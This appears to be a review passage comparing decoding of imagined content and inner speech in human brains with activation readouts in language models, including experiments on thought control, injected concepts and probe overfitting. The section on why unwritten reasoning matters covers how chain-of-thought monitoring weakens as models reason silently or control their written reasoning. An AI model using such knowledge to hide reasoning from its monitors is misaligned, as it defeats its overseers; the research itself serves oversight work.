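Closing the eyes can also confound decoding. In EEG, the most reliable signal of imagined content is in the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second) at the back of the head, and closing the eyes strengthens this rhythm. People often imagine with their eyes closed and look with them open, so Zhang and colleagues warn that a difference in alpha power may reflect whether the eyes are open or closed. If the eyes stay closed on every imagery trial, eye closure alone cannot help a decoder distinguish an imagined lime from an imagined tangerine. But it can mislead researchers when they compare imagining with seeing, or when people close their eyes more for some items than others.

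A language model's writing can reveal the content it is thinking about, much as a person's eye movements can. If a model that is supposed to be thinking of limes starts writing about fruit, a decoder can pick up the content from the text alone. Researchers therefore make the model write the same unrelated sentence in every condition.

### Copying a sentence while thinking about something else

Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In the comparison condition the instruction was not to think about the word. Both prompts told the model to write nothing else. Lindsey then measured how closely the activation $h$ at each token of the copied sentence pointed in the direction of the concept vector $v$:

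$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In every model, the concept was stronger under "think" than under "don't think". The difference usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1 the concept fell to baseline by the last layer, but in the Claude 3 models it was still present there, as though the model were close to outputting the word. Offering a reward for thinking about the word strengthened the concept about as much as asking directly. In most models the concept also stayed above baseline under "don't think".

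*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment with the J-lens. In the citrus example, "orange" already goes beyond the cue, which said only "citrus fruits". Another prompt went further by asking Claude to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence about a painting. At one token, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". Neither number was in the expression, so the J-lens was not just picking up the cue.

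The same team also gave the model two things to think about at once. Citrus fruits and farm animals shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. When one appeared in the J-lens's top ten, the other did too 46 percent of the time, against 53 percent in a shuffled control. This result looks much as it would if each mention had independently left a trace. But citrus fruits and the answer to the sum shared a token only 9 percent of the time, against 29 percent in the control. If a mention simply left a trace that spread over the sentence, it is not obvious why the sum would displace the fruit.

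### Replications on open models

A replication on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, added a condition that Lindsey's version lacked: a prompt to write the sentence that didn't mention the concept. It paired each of 50 concepts with each of 50 sentences. Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 "think" trials, mostly because it worked the concept into the sentence. It failed in only 4 of the 2,500 "don't think" trials, where it removed the concept from the sentence. For example, when told not to think about bread while writing a sentence about fresh bread baking in the oven, it wrote about "warm material" in a "heated compartment".

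Excluding all the failures left 1,784 usable concept-sentence pairs. The concept was probably strongest in the discarded "think" trials, so the remaining trials may understate the effect. The discarded trials also show that the concept was often close to appearing in the output, which complicates the idea that the model represents it without affecting the output.

The effect measured by cosine similarity was consistent but small, well within the spread of values for unrelated concepts. The result was far clearer with a verbalizer, which generated a description of the activation at each token. Another language model then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept.

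| Instruction to Gemma 3 27B | Mean score per token | Mean of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention of the concept | 0.04 | 0.2 |

These scores cover 8 concepts and 16 sentences. The near-zero score without a mention suggests that the verbalizer rarely invents these concepts from nothing. But it may turn a slight hint of blood into a vivid passage about blood, so we cannot tell from a score of 54.4 how strong the concept was in the activations.

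In Gemma, concept vectors made with Lindsey's recipe were poor at separating text about a concept from unrelated text, so the main results use vectors taken from the tokens of the concept word in ordinary sentences.

Another replication covered 14 open-weight models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the concept more strongly under "think" than under "don't think", with no clear trend by size.

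A broader measurement put 25 models through six tests with the same copying task. Five of the tests used a standard measure of sensitivity, $d'$, which divides a difference between two averages by the ordinary variation around them:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_1$ might be the average strength of the concept under "think" and $\mu_0$ its average with no instruction. The sixth test used a rank correlation. The combined score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect control, and the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model from Meta, scored highest. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with their reasoning effort set to low, scored lowest.

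The individual tests are more interesting than the ranking:

- Nearly every model could raise a concept when told to think about it.
- Almost none could push it below the level it had with no instruction, though that level leaves little room to go lower.
- Most could follow a request to think at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4.
- Many could confine the concept to the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, and did best at the end.
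- None could confine it to a particular layer.

The concept also stayed elevated when the researchers replaced copying with algebra problems of increasing difficulty, and thinking about it did not measurably worsen the answers. The ability seems to come from ordinary training. In Olmo, a family of models with public training checkpoints, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.38 at the end of base training, then changed little.

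The Gemma replication and the 25-model measurement both found the concept strongest at certain tokens, but the likely explanations differ. In Gemma it peaked on words such as "the", "of" and "in", where the concept could plausibly come next, as "blood" could after "They watched the". This suggests that the concept was a candidate for the next word. In the 25-model measurement, an average across 20 of the models was highest on punctuation and on words like "the". These tokens may have more room for extra content because they carry less of their own. Words like "the" fit both explanations, but punctuation fits the second better because a noun like "blood" rarely follows a full stop. More than one mechanism may be involved.

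### Why "don't think" is a poor baseline

Subtracting the result for "don't think" from the result for "think" controls for the concept's name, which appears in both prompts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of "think". "Don't think" is also an instruction with its own effects. The subtraction overstates the effect of "think" if "don't think" suppresses the concept, and understates it if "don't think" makes the concept more prominent.

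The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 1987 that trying not to think of a white bear can make the thought more insistent. In the J-lens experiments, too, the concept appeared about as often when the model was told "don't think about X" as when X was simply mentioned. It appeared much less often when the model was told that X was irrelevant to the task. The replication on 14 models found no such advantage for the "irrelevant" wording when it measured cosine similarity, so the best way to phrase the instruction may depend on the readout.

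A prompt that never mentions the concept is a cleaner baseline because there is nothing to suppress. But it allows the opposite mistake, since the "think" prompt differs from it in both naming the concept and instructing the model to think about it. In both the category task and the arithmetic task in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, just naming the concept put it at the top of the J-lens on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Most of the difference between "think" and no mention could therefore come from priming by the concept's name.

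The researchers' scoring probably makes priming look more powerful than it is. They counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first at any layer and any token. Suppose they took 250 independent readings per trial, from 25 layers at 10 tokens. If a bare mention put the concept first in 1 percent of readings, 92 percent of trials would count as positive. If an instruction to think about the concept put it first in 5 percent of readings, nearly all trials would count as positive, so the fivefold difference would almost disappear. Real readings are not independent, but the scoring would still shrink the difference to some degree. Averaging over readings would be more informative.

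Lindsey included prompts that mention the concept without asking the model to think about it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller than for direct instructions, or absent. This is good evidence that a positive or negative phrase near the word cannot explain the main result. But we can't use it to measure how much of the concept's strength comes from the mention when the model is told to think about it, because both the positive and negative versions mention the concept.

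The same difficulty affects research on prohibitions. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe something, such as an arctic environment. The prompt contained an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or no reference to bears. They trained probes to detect the concept and averaged the activations over all tokens. In the first layer, the average probe score was 0.16 with no mention of the concept, 0.76 with the instruction to include it and 0.79 with the prohibition.

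That looks like a white bear effect, but the average may include the tokens of the instruction, where the words "white bear" appear. The first layer encodes little besides those words. When the researchers used only the last token, the prohibition still raised the score in early layers, from 0.39 to 0.67 at its peak, but the effect faded in later layers. Overall, they found the concept strongest when the model had to include it, weaker when the prompt prohibited it, and weakest when the prompt didn't mention it. They did not claim a full white bear effect.

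The probes also detected the concept when the prohibition described it without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". This rules out the name as the only cause, but a description is also a cue, and the baseline prompts contained no such description.

### Controlling a thought or keeping track of a task

Researchers disagree about what it would show if a concept were represented more strongly when a model is told to think about it than when the concept is merely mentioned. Lindsey describes this as a highly imperfect form of intentional control over internal states. A sceptic can reply that any model has to keep an instruction available to follow it, so its activations may hold something like a note, "side topic: bread, intensity: 4", which a concept vector for bread would pick up. "Don't think about bread" would leave a note too, perhaps "avoid: bread", but in a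 direction that the usual bread vector barely detects. The low reading would then seem to show that the information was gone, when it had only changed form.

The researchers who measured the 25 models accept that this is possible, but say that such a note broadly fits what they wanted to measure. The models represented the concept differently depending on the instruction, and responded much less to sentences that only resembled an instruction. The researchers would count this as control whatever the mechanism.

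Some evidence favours the sceptic. At intermediate layers in the citrus experiment, the J-lens showed "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the task rather than the fruit. The effect also appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which makes a sophisticated ability to monitor and adjust internal states seem unlikely. One simpler proposal is that the instruction marks the concept as worth attending to, and the attention operation then carries it into the tokens of the copied sentence. The failure to target a layer fits this proposal but supports it only weakly, because ordinary text does little to teach a model to tell its layers apart.

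The sum is harder to explain as a note. "Evaluate 3² − 2" does not contain the answer, so the model must have calculated it while copying. But a bare mention was nearly as effective in the arithmetic task, so the model may do this whether or not it is asked to. Then the content would be internally generated but not under much control.

Researchers studying people can look for content in a sensory form. Harrison and Tong found that patterns for remembered gratings resembled the patterns for gratings people saw but did not attend to, which a verbal note such as "remember the tilted one" would not explain. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They had Gemma 3 27B write a fixed caption for a picture while imagining a different object, then searched the model's activations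 for the imagined object using directions derived from pictures of it.

In layers 37 to 53 of 62, "imagine" produced a stronger match than "do not think about" for 85 to 93 percent of 150 concepts. Unrelated objects showed no consistent difference. This is a form of cross-decoding, but pictures and words converge in this model's later layers. A picture's direction was closest to the matching word's direction for only 4 percent of concepts at layer 13, compared with 67 percent at layer 53. A picture-based decoder in the later layers may therefore be responding to the word.

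When a decoder outputs "bread", the cautious interpretation is that bread is relevant to what the model is doing. To say that the model is imagining bread, a researcher would need to find something that the instruction did not already supply.

### A design with four conditions

Comparing four prompts would at least separate priming from the effect of the instruction. Each asks the model to copy the same sentence and differs only in what follows:

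- **Think:** "Think about limes while you write."
- **Ignore:** "Limes are irrelevant to this task."
- **Bare mention:** "For what it's worth, I often think about limes."
- **No mention:** a neutral remark of similar length.

For example, the average strength of "lime" on some scale might be 60 when the model is told to think about it, 50 when the word is only mentioned, 20 when the model is told to ignore it, and 2 when the word isn't mentioned.

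| Contrast | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mention minus no mention | 48 | Priming by the name |
| Think minus bare mention | 10 | What the instruction to think adds |
| Bare mention minus ignore | 30 | What the instruction to ignore removes |
| Ignore minus no mention | 18 | What remains despite that instruction |
| Think minus ignore | 40 | The full range, with raising and lowering combined |

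An experimenter who ran only the "think" and "ignore" conditions would report a difference of 40 and might attribute it to the model representing limes more strongly under "think", when three quarters of it would come from the model suppressing them under "ignore".

Several details affect whether the contrasts can be trusted. The researcher should read only the tokens of the copied sentence, not the cue. Feeding the sentence to the model token by token avoids the uneven loss of trials seen in the Gemma replication, because every trial is kept. It is still worth recording how often the model would have departed from the sentence if left to write it. Each condition needs several wordings because results vary a lot between them. Scoring an unrelated concept, such as "violin", on every trial reveals any general rise in scores that isn't specific to limes.

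In a stricter version based on Harrison and Tong's design, every prompt mentions both limes and violins, then asks the model to think about whichever came first or second, with the order varied. Priming should then be about equal for both, and the words "first" and "second" do not identify the content. If the decoder's output matches the selected item, the mention alone cannot explain it. The result still would not show whether the model is imagining limes or keeping track of which item it has to think about. A task whose answer the prompt never states, like the sum, would be better evidence of imagining, provided the decoder detects the answer more strongly when the model is instructed to think about the sum than when the prompt only mentions it.

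### Whether the system can tell imagined from presented content

People have to make a similar distinction in their own minds to the one an outside observer makes when decoding imagined content. Psychologists call this reality monitoring. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) asked people to look for a faint pattern in noise while imagining one. They were more likely to report a real pattern when they were imagining the same one. This suggests that the brain combines imagined and sensory signals and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. Imagery is usually too weak to be treated as real, but very vivid imagery can be mistaken for perception.

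Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier can detect content that is too weak for the person to experience. When a decoder and a participant disagree, the participant is therefore not necessarily mistaken or lying.

For language models, researchers have mostly studied this with injected concepts. Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" into Claude models while they read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name a word related to the concept when asked what they were thinking about, and could also repeat the sentence exactly when asked. All of them performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

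Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the test harder by adding images. They told six vision-language models that a "thought" separate from the image might have been injected. Each model had to name what it saw, say whether a thought had been injected, and name that thought. With a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 34.7 percent of trials. False alarms occurred 3 times in 972. When the prompt instead asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the exact concept word 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent in the main task. None of the other five models clearly beat this kind of baseline.

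With an unrelated object in the image, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7 to 2.7 percent. It usually still named the visible object correctly but no longer reported the injection. Photographs had the same effect as generated images. LLaVA-1.5-7B's success rate, however, rose from 6.7 to 16.0 percent.

Gemma's reports show a pattern similar to the human threshold. Gemma never reported seeing the concept at the weakest injection strength, but did so in 22.7 percent of trials at the main strength and 51 percent at twice that strength. When the injected concept matched the object in the image, Gemma almost always reported seeing it and rarely reported a thought as well.

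The source that Gemma reported depended on the wording of the prompt and on where the concept entered the network, as well as on strength. Removing the prompt's statement that thoughts were separate from the image raised false sightings from 23 to 65 percent. Asking about the injected thought before asking about the image reduced correct reports to zero. When the researchers injected picture-based directions at the image's own tokens, Gemma reported seeing the object in up to 62 percent of trials and almost never reported a thought. That answer is understandable, since the injection closely imitates the effect of a real image.

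These results may not carry over to content that a model generates in response to an instruction, because such content probably resembles real input less than an injected vector does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers used a probe for programming language, after removing the part of it that the J-lens reads. Instructing the model to imagine JavaScript code as Python raised "python" in the J-lens but barely moved this probe. Real Python code moved it strongly. The same pattern held for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

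So the model's activations distinguished the imagined property from the real one, regardless of how the model would have answered questions about them. A researcher who finds "python" in the J-lens can use the probe to check whether the code is really Python or the prompt only instructs the model to pretend it is.

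## Decoding inner speech and unwritten reasoning

Inner speech means producing words silently, without trying to move the mouth. Researchers want to decode it mainly because doing so might let people who have lost their speech to paralysis communicate. Inner speech is also the closest human counterpart to a language model working something out without writing it down.

Silent words are harder to decode than spoken ones, partly because nothing marks when they begin. A microphone records precisely when a spoken word starts, but with a silent word the experimenter knows only when the cue appeared. The person may start at once, hesitate, or say the word twice. Suppose the activity that distinguishes one word from another lasts half a second, somewhere within a 1.5-second window. Compared with averaging over the correct half second, averaging over the whole window cuts the signal to a third, but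 it reduces the noise only by a factor of √3 if the noise is independent from moment to moment. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls to 58 percent of its value in the correct half second.

Labels for inner speech are scarce because it leaves no transcript. By contrast, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, could use EEG and MEG from 723 people reading or listening to five million words because the text supplied a label for each word.

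People asked to say a word silently may also partly articulate it by tensing the tongue or throat. A decoder could then be detecting the movement, much as the decoders in the mental rotation experiment picked up eye movements.

### Eight words in two people

In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024), Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues recorded from two men with spinal cord injuries who could still speak. They recorded single neurons in the supramarginal gyrus, a region on the side of the brain that helps process the sounds of words. On each trial the participant saw or heard a word, waited half a second, and then had 1.5 seconds to say it silently. After another pause he said it aloud. Six of the words were real, such as "spoon" and "python", and two were made up, "nifzig" and "bindip". In the real-time version, the screen showed the decoder's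 answer in place of the cue to speak.

| Average accuracy (chance is 12.5%) | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent words, decoded after the session | 55% | 24% |
| Silent words, decoded in real time | 79% | 23% |
| Spoken words, decoded after the session | 74% | 21% |

To check for movement, the team also recorded from the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and position signals from the body. Activity there rose when participants spoke aloud but not when they spoke silently, which is good evidence against obvious mouth movements. But the electrodes were in the arm and hand area, where activity differed little between words spoken aloud, so they might have missed a slight movement of the tongue.

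The decoded signal could also come from the cue. A decoder could distinguish the words even during the pause before inner speech, so some trace of the cue, or early rehearsal, was present. Accuracy was higher during inner speech, which Wandelt and colleagues took as evidence of newly generated activity. Some of that rise could come from averaging over 1.5 seconds instead of half a second. However, the team also counted word-selective neurons in 50-millisecond steps, which avoids this problem, and the count still rose during inner speech.

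The difference between the two men is harder to explain. The second man's decoder was right in about 103 of 448 real-time trials (23 percent), too far above the 56 expected from guessing to be luck. His spoken words were just as hard to decode, so the problem was not simply that he was bad at inner speech. His electrodes picked up more neurons per session than the first man's, 80 on average compared with 33, but fewer of them responded differently to different words.

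Electrode placement is the most likely explanation. Surgeons had chosen the sites using brain scans taken during grasping tasks, because the clinical trial aimed to restore hand movement. The shape of the supramarginal gyrus also differs between people, and the first man had 96 electrodes there while the second had only 64. Wandelt and colleagues suggest scanning people during language tasks before choosing a site.

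The results therefore establish that this region can carry silent words, in at least two people. They say almost nothing about how well the method would work for a third. The average real-time accuracy is 51 percent, which describes neither man. With two people, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for an average is

$$51 \pm 12.7 \times \frac{39.6}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 51 \pm 356$$

where 39.6 is the standard deviation of the two scores and 12.7 is the multiplier for a sample of two. The interval is far wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100. Recording more trials from the same two men would not narrow it much, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

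In experiments on language models, prompts correspond to trials and models correspond to human subjects. A result from a thousand prompts on one model can be precise and still not hold for another model. Most results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but the same company trained all three models.

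### The same words, but weaker

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people. ALS or a stroke had left three of them (T12, T15 and T16) with speech that strangers could not understand. The fourth, T17, could move only his eyes.

The team used seven short words and seven tasks: trying to say the word aloud, mouthing it, three kinds of inner speech (including imagining producing the word and imagining hearing it), listening to it, and reading it silently. In three participants, a decoder could tell the words apart in all seven tasks from one small area low in the motor cortex. For participant T12, accuracy was 98 percent for attempted speech and 73 percent for imagining producing the word, compared with 14.3 percent by chance. For T16, accuracy was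 higher for words she only heard (92 percent) than for words she tried to say (80 percent). So a word decoded from this area may be one the person is only hearing or reading.

Electrode placement mattered here too. Electrodes in T16's hand area, at most a few centimetres away, did not yield a usable signal for all of the speech tasks. This supports placement as an explanation for the gap between Wandelt's two participants.

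Kunz and colleagues found strong evidence that inner speech and attempted speech share patterns of brain activity. Activity for a given word was highly correlated across tasks, and words whose patterns were far apart in attempted speech were also far apart in inner speech, though the distances were smaller. A decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded inner speech above chance. The brain might keep silent words from reaching the mouth by using these shared patterns more weakly. It could instead have used unrelated patterns for silent and attempted words, so that only one kind drives the muscles.

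This raised the worry that, if inner speech is just faint attempted speech, a speech device might say aloud things its users meant to keep to themselves.

The first recordings could not show whether attempted and inner speech differed in any other way, because each task had its own block of trials. Firing rates drift over a session, so a difference between blocks might reflect only the time of recording. The same problem inflated the attention results of Yan and colleagues. The team therefore repeated the experiment with attempted and inner speech in random order. A large difference remained, and they called its direction the "motor-intent" dimension.

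A simplified formula shows how the pieces fit together. Let $u_w$ be the pattern for word $w$, $b$ a constant background, and $m$ the motor-intent pattern:

$$x_{\text{attempted}} = b + u_w + m, \qquad x_{\text{inner}} = b + \alpha u_w, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

A decoder that reads only $u_w$ sees an inner word as a weak attempted word. If it also reads $m$, it can tell whether the person is trying to speak. Kunz and colleagues tested this by removing the motor-intent direction from the recordings:

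$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is $m$ scaled to length 1. Without this direction, decoders confused attempted and inner versions of the same word more often, but identified the word about as well as before. The direction therefore carried information about whether the word was attempted or inner, and little about which word it was. It was just as clear in T17, who produced no movement in either case, so it cannot simply reflect feedback from moving lips.

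### Sentences, and words nobody asked for

Three participants then used a decoder in real time while silently saying whole sentences shown on a screen. The team trained it on up to an hour of inner speech plus earlier recordings of attempted speech. They scored it by word error rate, which counts the words the decoder substituted, left out or added, and divides by the number of words in the sentence:

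$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. Two of the participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent. Part of that accuracy comes from a language model in the decoder that favours likely sentences. Even at the highest error rate, the decoding went far beyond choosing one word from eight.

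These participants were all following instructions, so Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. They gave T12 memory tasks that people tend to solve by talking to themselves. In one, she memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Someone doing this might silently repeat "up, right, up". Two other tasks used similar hand movements but gave her less reason to use words.

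| What T12 had to remember | Likely strategy | Directions decodable from the speech area? |
|---|---|---|
| Three arrows | Repeating the words silently | Yes, at all three positions |
| One arrow | None needed | No |
| Three connected lines | Picturing the shape | No |

A decoder that was reading plans for hand movements should have worked on all three tasks. The directions were represented more strongly when the team asked her to remember the arrows in words than when they asked her to remember them as a picture. A decoder trained on her attempts to say the direction words also worked above chance while she was silently remembering them. T16 showed the effect more weakly, and only once she had started moving.

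T15 and T16 also counted coloured shapes in a grid, without being told how to count. The researchers used a decoder trained on instructed inner speech, restricted it to number words, and made it choose each number independently of the ones before. Otherwise, a language model could have produced a count by itself, because "four" often follows "three". The decoded numbers rose by 0.48 per position in the sequence for T15 and 0.33 for T16. Perfect decoding of "one, two, three" would give 1. The numbers did not rise when the same restricted decoder processed inner speech about other things.

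With an ordinary large vocabulary, the decoder recovered much less. It produced an average of 0.45 numbers during counting for T15 and 2 for T16, compared with almost none during unrelated sentences. When participants thought about something open-ended, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, though it contained more words than when they tried to clear their minds. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the occasional plausible phrases because they could not tell whether these matched what the person had been thinking.

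### Two ways to keep inner speech private

For devices meant to decode attempted speech, the team trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech, labelling the inner speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, it produced very little output during inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. The team has not tested this in real time. The training examples were sentences participants were instructed to produce, so the decoder might be less reliable at suppressing spontaneous thoughts.

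A device designed to decode inner speech can use a silent password, ignoring inner speech until it detects a particular keyword. In a real-time test with participant T12, the system was right about whether she had used the keyword 98.75 percent of the time. That is one error in about 80 trials, in one person. A device that listens all day would need a very low rate of false unlocking.

Both safeguards change the decoder, not the brain signal, so anyone with the raw recordings could still train a different decoder on them. Researchers who monitor language models have equivalent access by design, because they want to read exactly the content that the model will not output.

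### Heard stories, imagined stories and cooperation

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a different approach to decoding inner speech that doesn't require surgery. The researchers scanned three people with fMRI while each listened to about 16 hours of stories, then fitted an encoding model that predicted brain activity from the meaning of the words. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to propose continuations of the text and kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan. The output usually captured the gist but not the exact wording. For example, when a speaker in a story said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about not having started to learn to drive.

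They then tested the decoder on stories the participants only imagined telling. Each person imagined five one-minute stories in the scanner and told them aloud outside it, which gave the researchers transcripts for comparison. The decoded text was always more similar to the correct transcript than to the other four. This cross-decoding from hearing to imagining suggests that the two share representations of meaning. However, picking one story out of five is much easier than getting the words right, and the participants already knew the stories well.

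The decoder also depended on cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance, so each person had to lie still for many hours of training. Even after training, people could resist by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story while listening, which made the decoder worse at recovering the story they were hearing.

Developers can record as many of a language model's activations as they like, and the model cannot refuse. But a monitor looking for one thought could still miss it while the model is working on a competing task. In the copying experiments, citrus fruits and the answer to a sum appeared at the same token in the J-lens much less often than chance would predict.

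### What a model holds and what it is about to write

Kunz and colleagues used the motor-intent dimension to separate words a person was trying to say from words the person only had in mind. In language models, the layer can be used to make roughly the same distinction.

When Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "nine" and "seven", which came from the calculation the model was holding. Partway through "crookedly", "edly" replaced them in the last few layers because it was the next piece of text the model was about to write.

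This switch is general. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places the useful range of the J-lens between about 38 and 92, on a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100. Within that range, the top-ranked word often stays the same across neighbouring tokens, as one would expect of a topic the model represents across several tokens. In the layers after it, which the researchers call "motor" layers, the top word changes from token to token.

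A probe placed there may therefore read planned output. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at layer 95 to tell "seven" from "eight", using sums that the model answers immediately. The probe could score almost perfectly by learning which number the model is about to write. It would find nothing on the sentence about the painting, because there the model is about to write "edly". The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model had not done the sum.

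Steps that never appear in the output are better evidence of content a model holds internally. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top first, at around layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers, where a reader of the activations could not easily tell the result of the calculation from the plan to write it. This is less of a problem for 21 and 42, because the model never wrote them.

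Some content can be decoded before the model writes it. When the model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the J-lens showed "fight", the word that would end the line several words later. The J-lens alone cannot distinguish a planned word from one the model will never write, so the researcher has to compare the readout with the text that follows.

A stricter test could follow the human experiment. The researcher would take one set of words and have the model write each word immediately, write it after a fixed sentence, or hold it in mind while copying that sentence, without ever writing it. Training a probe on one condition and testing it on the others would show how much the conditions share a code. The average difference between conditions would be a candidate for the model's motor-intent direction. Prompt wording could confound that difference, just as the separate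 blocks could in the first recordings. If every "hold" prompt contains the word "silently", the difference will partly reflect that word, so each condition needs many phrasings.

Silent counting shows that a model can also use content that the J-lens does not reveal. Numbers appeared in the J-lens when Claude had to count the characters in a line. When it only had to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared, even though it broke the lines in about the right place. Swapping the numbers in the J-lens changed Claude's answers to questions about line length but not where it broke the line, so it must have tracked the length in some other form.

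T12's memory for shapes is a close parallel. She had to reproduce the three connected lines, so she must have remembered them, but decoding her speech area revealed no trace of their directions. In both cases, the lack of words in the readout showed only that the information was not there in verbal form.

### Why unwritten reasoning matters now

Developers monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works best if the model needs to write down the steps that matter. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models need to do this less as they get better at predicting text.

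The standard measure of that skill is perplexity. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. The OpenAI team found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could separately make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

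The link between the first two skills makes sense, because ordinary text often skips steps, and a model that has to predict "49" straight after the sum has to do the multiplication internally. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and called on all leading developers to publish how the two measures relate in their own models. The post also points to looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before writing a token and so have more room to reason silently.

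The OpenAI team called its two measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, just as people who can add in their heads sometimes use paper. But the team expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more capable, which makes readouts from activations more important.

Some evidence suggests that such readouts can help. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when models that replace written reasoning with a small number of internal vectors had relied on a hint in the prompt. In mathematics and question answering, success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could access than on whether the reasoning was written. However, a monitor that can detect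 reliance on a hint may not be able to follow an argument.

### Is it inner speech?

People know from experience what inner speech is and can say whether they are using it. T12 reported that she could switch confidently between remembering arrows in words and as pictures. The first participant in the supramarginal study said that imagining the sound of a word felt more like his usual inner speech than picturing the written word. Researchers used both reports to interpret their recordings. Such reports have limits, because people differ in how much they think in words, and Kunz and colleagues doubt that a private monologue always consists of definite words that a decoder could recover.

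Researchers infer a language model's unwritten reasoning from its behaviour and from readouts. If the model gets a three-step sum right without writing any steps, it must have done some equivalent computation internally, but its behaviour does not show what form that computation took. The J-lens scores every activation against the model's vocabulary, so it can only return words, and it would do so even if the underlying process were nothing like speech.

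Those words are also ordered differently from the words in a silent monologue. When T15 counted shapes, the decoded numbers rose over time. In the sum, 21, 42 and 49 appeared in successive layers at a single token, before the model had written anything. They look more like intermediate results in a calculation than inner speech.

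## Fitting and validating a decoder without overfitting

Researchers fit most decoders to labelled examples, usually with far fewer examples than values per example. A brain region can contain thousands of voxels, and a language model's residual stream vector usually has thousands of dimensions. With so many values and so few examples, a decoder can get every training example right without having learned anything about the content it is meant to decode.

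### A perfect fit to random labels

Suppose a researcher has 100 examples with 5,000 features each, and labels them +1 for "lime" and −1 for "tangerine". A linear decoder fits them all if it has weights $w$ that satisfy

$$Xw = y$$

where each row of $X$ holds one example and $y$ holds the labels. This is 100 equations with 5,000 unknowns. If the examples are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible $y$. The researcher could assign the labels by flipping a coin and the decoder would still score 100 percent on them.

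The same thing happens on paper with three points that don't lie on one line, because a straight line can separate red points from blue however they are coloured. With four points, this can fail, for example when opposite corners of a square share a colour. Adding examples makes arbitrary labels harder to fit, but only slowly. With 5,000 features and 10,000 examples, a linear decoder can still perfectly fit about half of all possible labellings.

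Regularisation makes this kind of fit harder by penalising large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a standard version, for probes that tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Fitting the probe means minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

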